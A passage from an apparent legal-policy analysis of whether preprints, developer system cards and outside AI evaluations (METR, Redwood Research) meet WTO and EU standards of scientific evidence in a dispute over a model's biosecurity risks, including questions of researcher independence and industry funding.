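In its 2008 test, the WTO Appellate Body asked for scientific rigour but did not say that a study must have appeared in a journal. Hong and colleagues' preprint should pass, because anyone can check that they registered their plans, had an independent statistician allocate the participants and did not tell the assessors who was in which group. Zhang and colleagues' study appears on the website of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Requiring journal publication would also exclude most evidence about current models. According to the METR post about the trial, four new frontier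 models came out while the novices were in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis is a harder case because they presented it in a newsletter. Their recount of fragments is transparent enough for another expert to assess. But the Commission would depend most on their claim that newer models give better advice, and would be wise to check it by asking Kestrel the same questions. It could do this with a computer and a molecular biologist, without another eight weeks in a laboratory.

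System cards are most persuasive when the developer admits something against its own interest. A company has little to gain from telling regulators that its model could help someone make a weapon, although it may not mind customers thinking the model is powerful. Its reassurances deserve more caution. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its September card itself. But the Commission risks another annulment if it quotes the alarming findings in Kestrel's card and ignores the developer's reasons for thinking the safeguards sufficient.

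Outside testing doesn't fully solve the problem. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. After the July incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore cannot support claims about the weeks before.

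Funding and jobs also link researchers in this field to the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. Zhang has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which may produce some of the next studies.

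These connections would not automatically disqualify the research. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body tolerated an expert's unrelated industry links, but not the appointment of experts who had helped write the assessments in dispute. A METR researcher was a senior author of the novice trial, so he could hardly advise a panel on whether the Commission was right to discount it. The same would apply to METR's testers if the dispute depended on their time-horizon figures. A panel might struggle to find six people who understand these experiments and had no part in any of them.

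In the EU courts, the independence of the people who assess the risk for the Commission would matter more than that of every author they cite. The AI Act's scientific panel could help meet *Pfizer*'s conditions for expert advice by explaining how much weight it gave the trial, the system card and the outside tests. The Commission can also evaluate Kestrel under Article 92, which would give it evidence about the right model from tests that the developer had neither designed nor approved.
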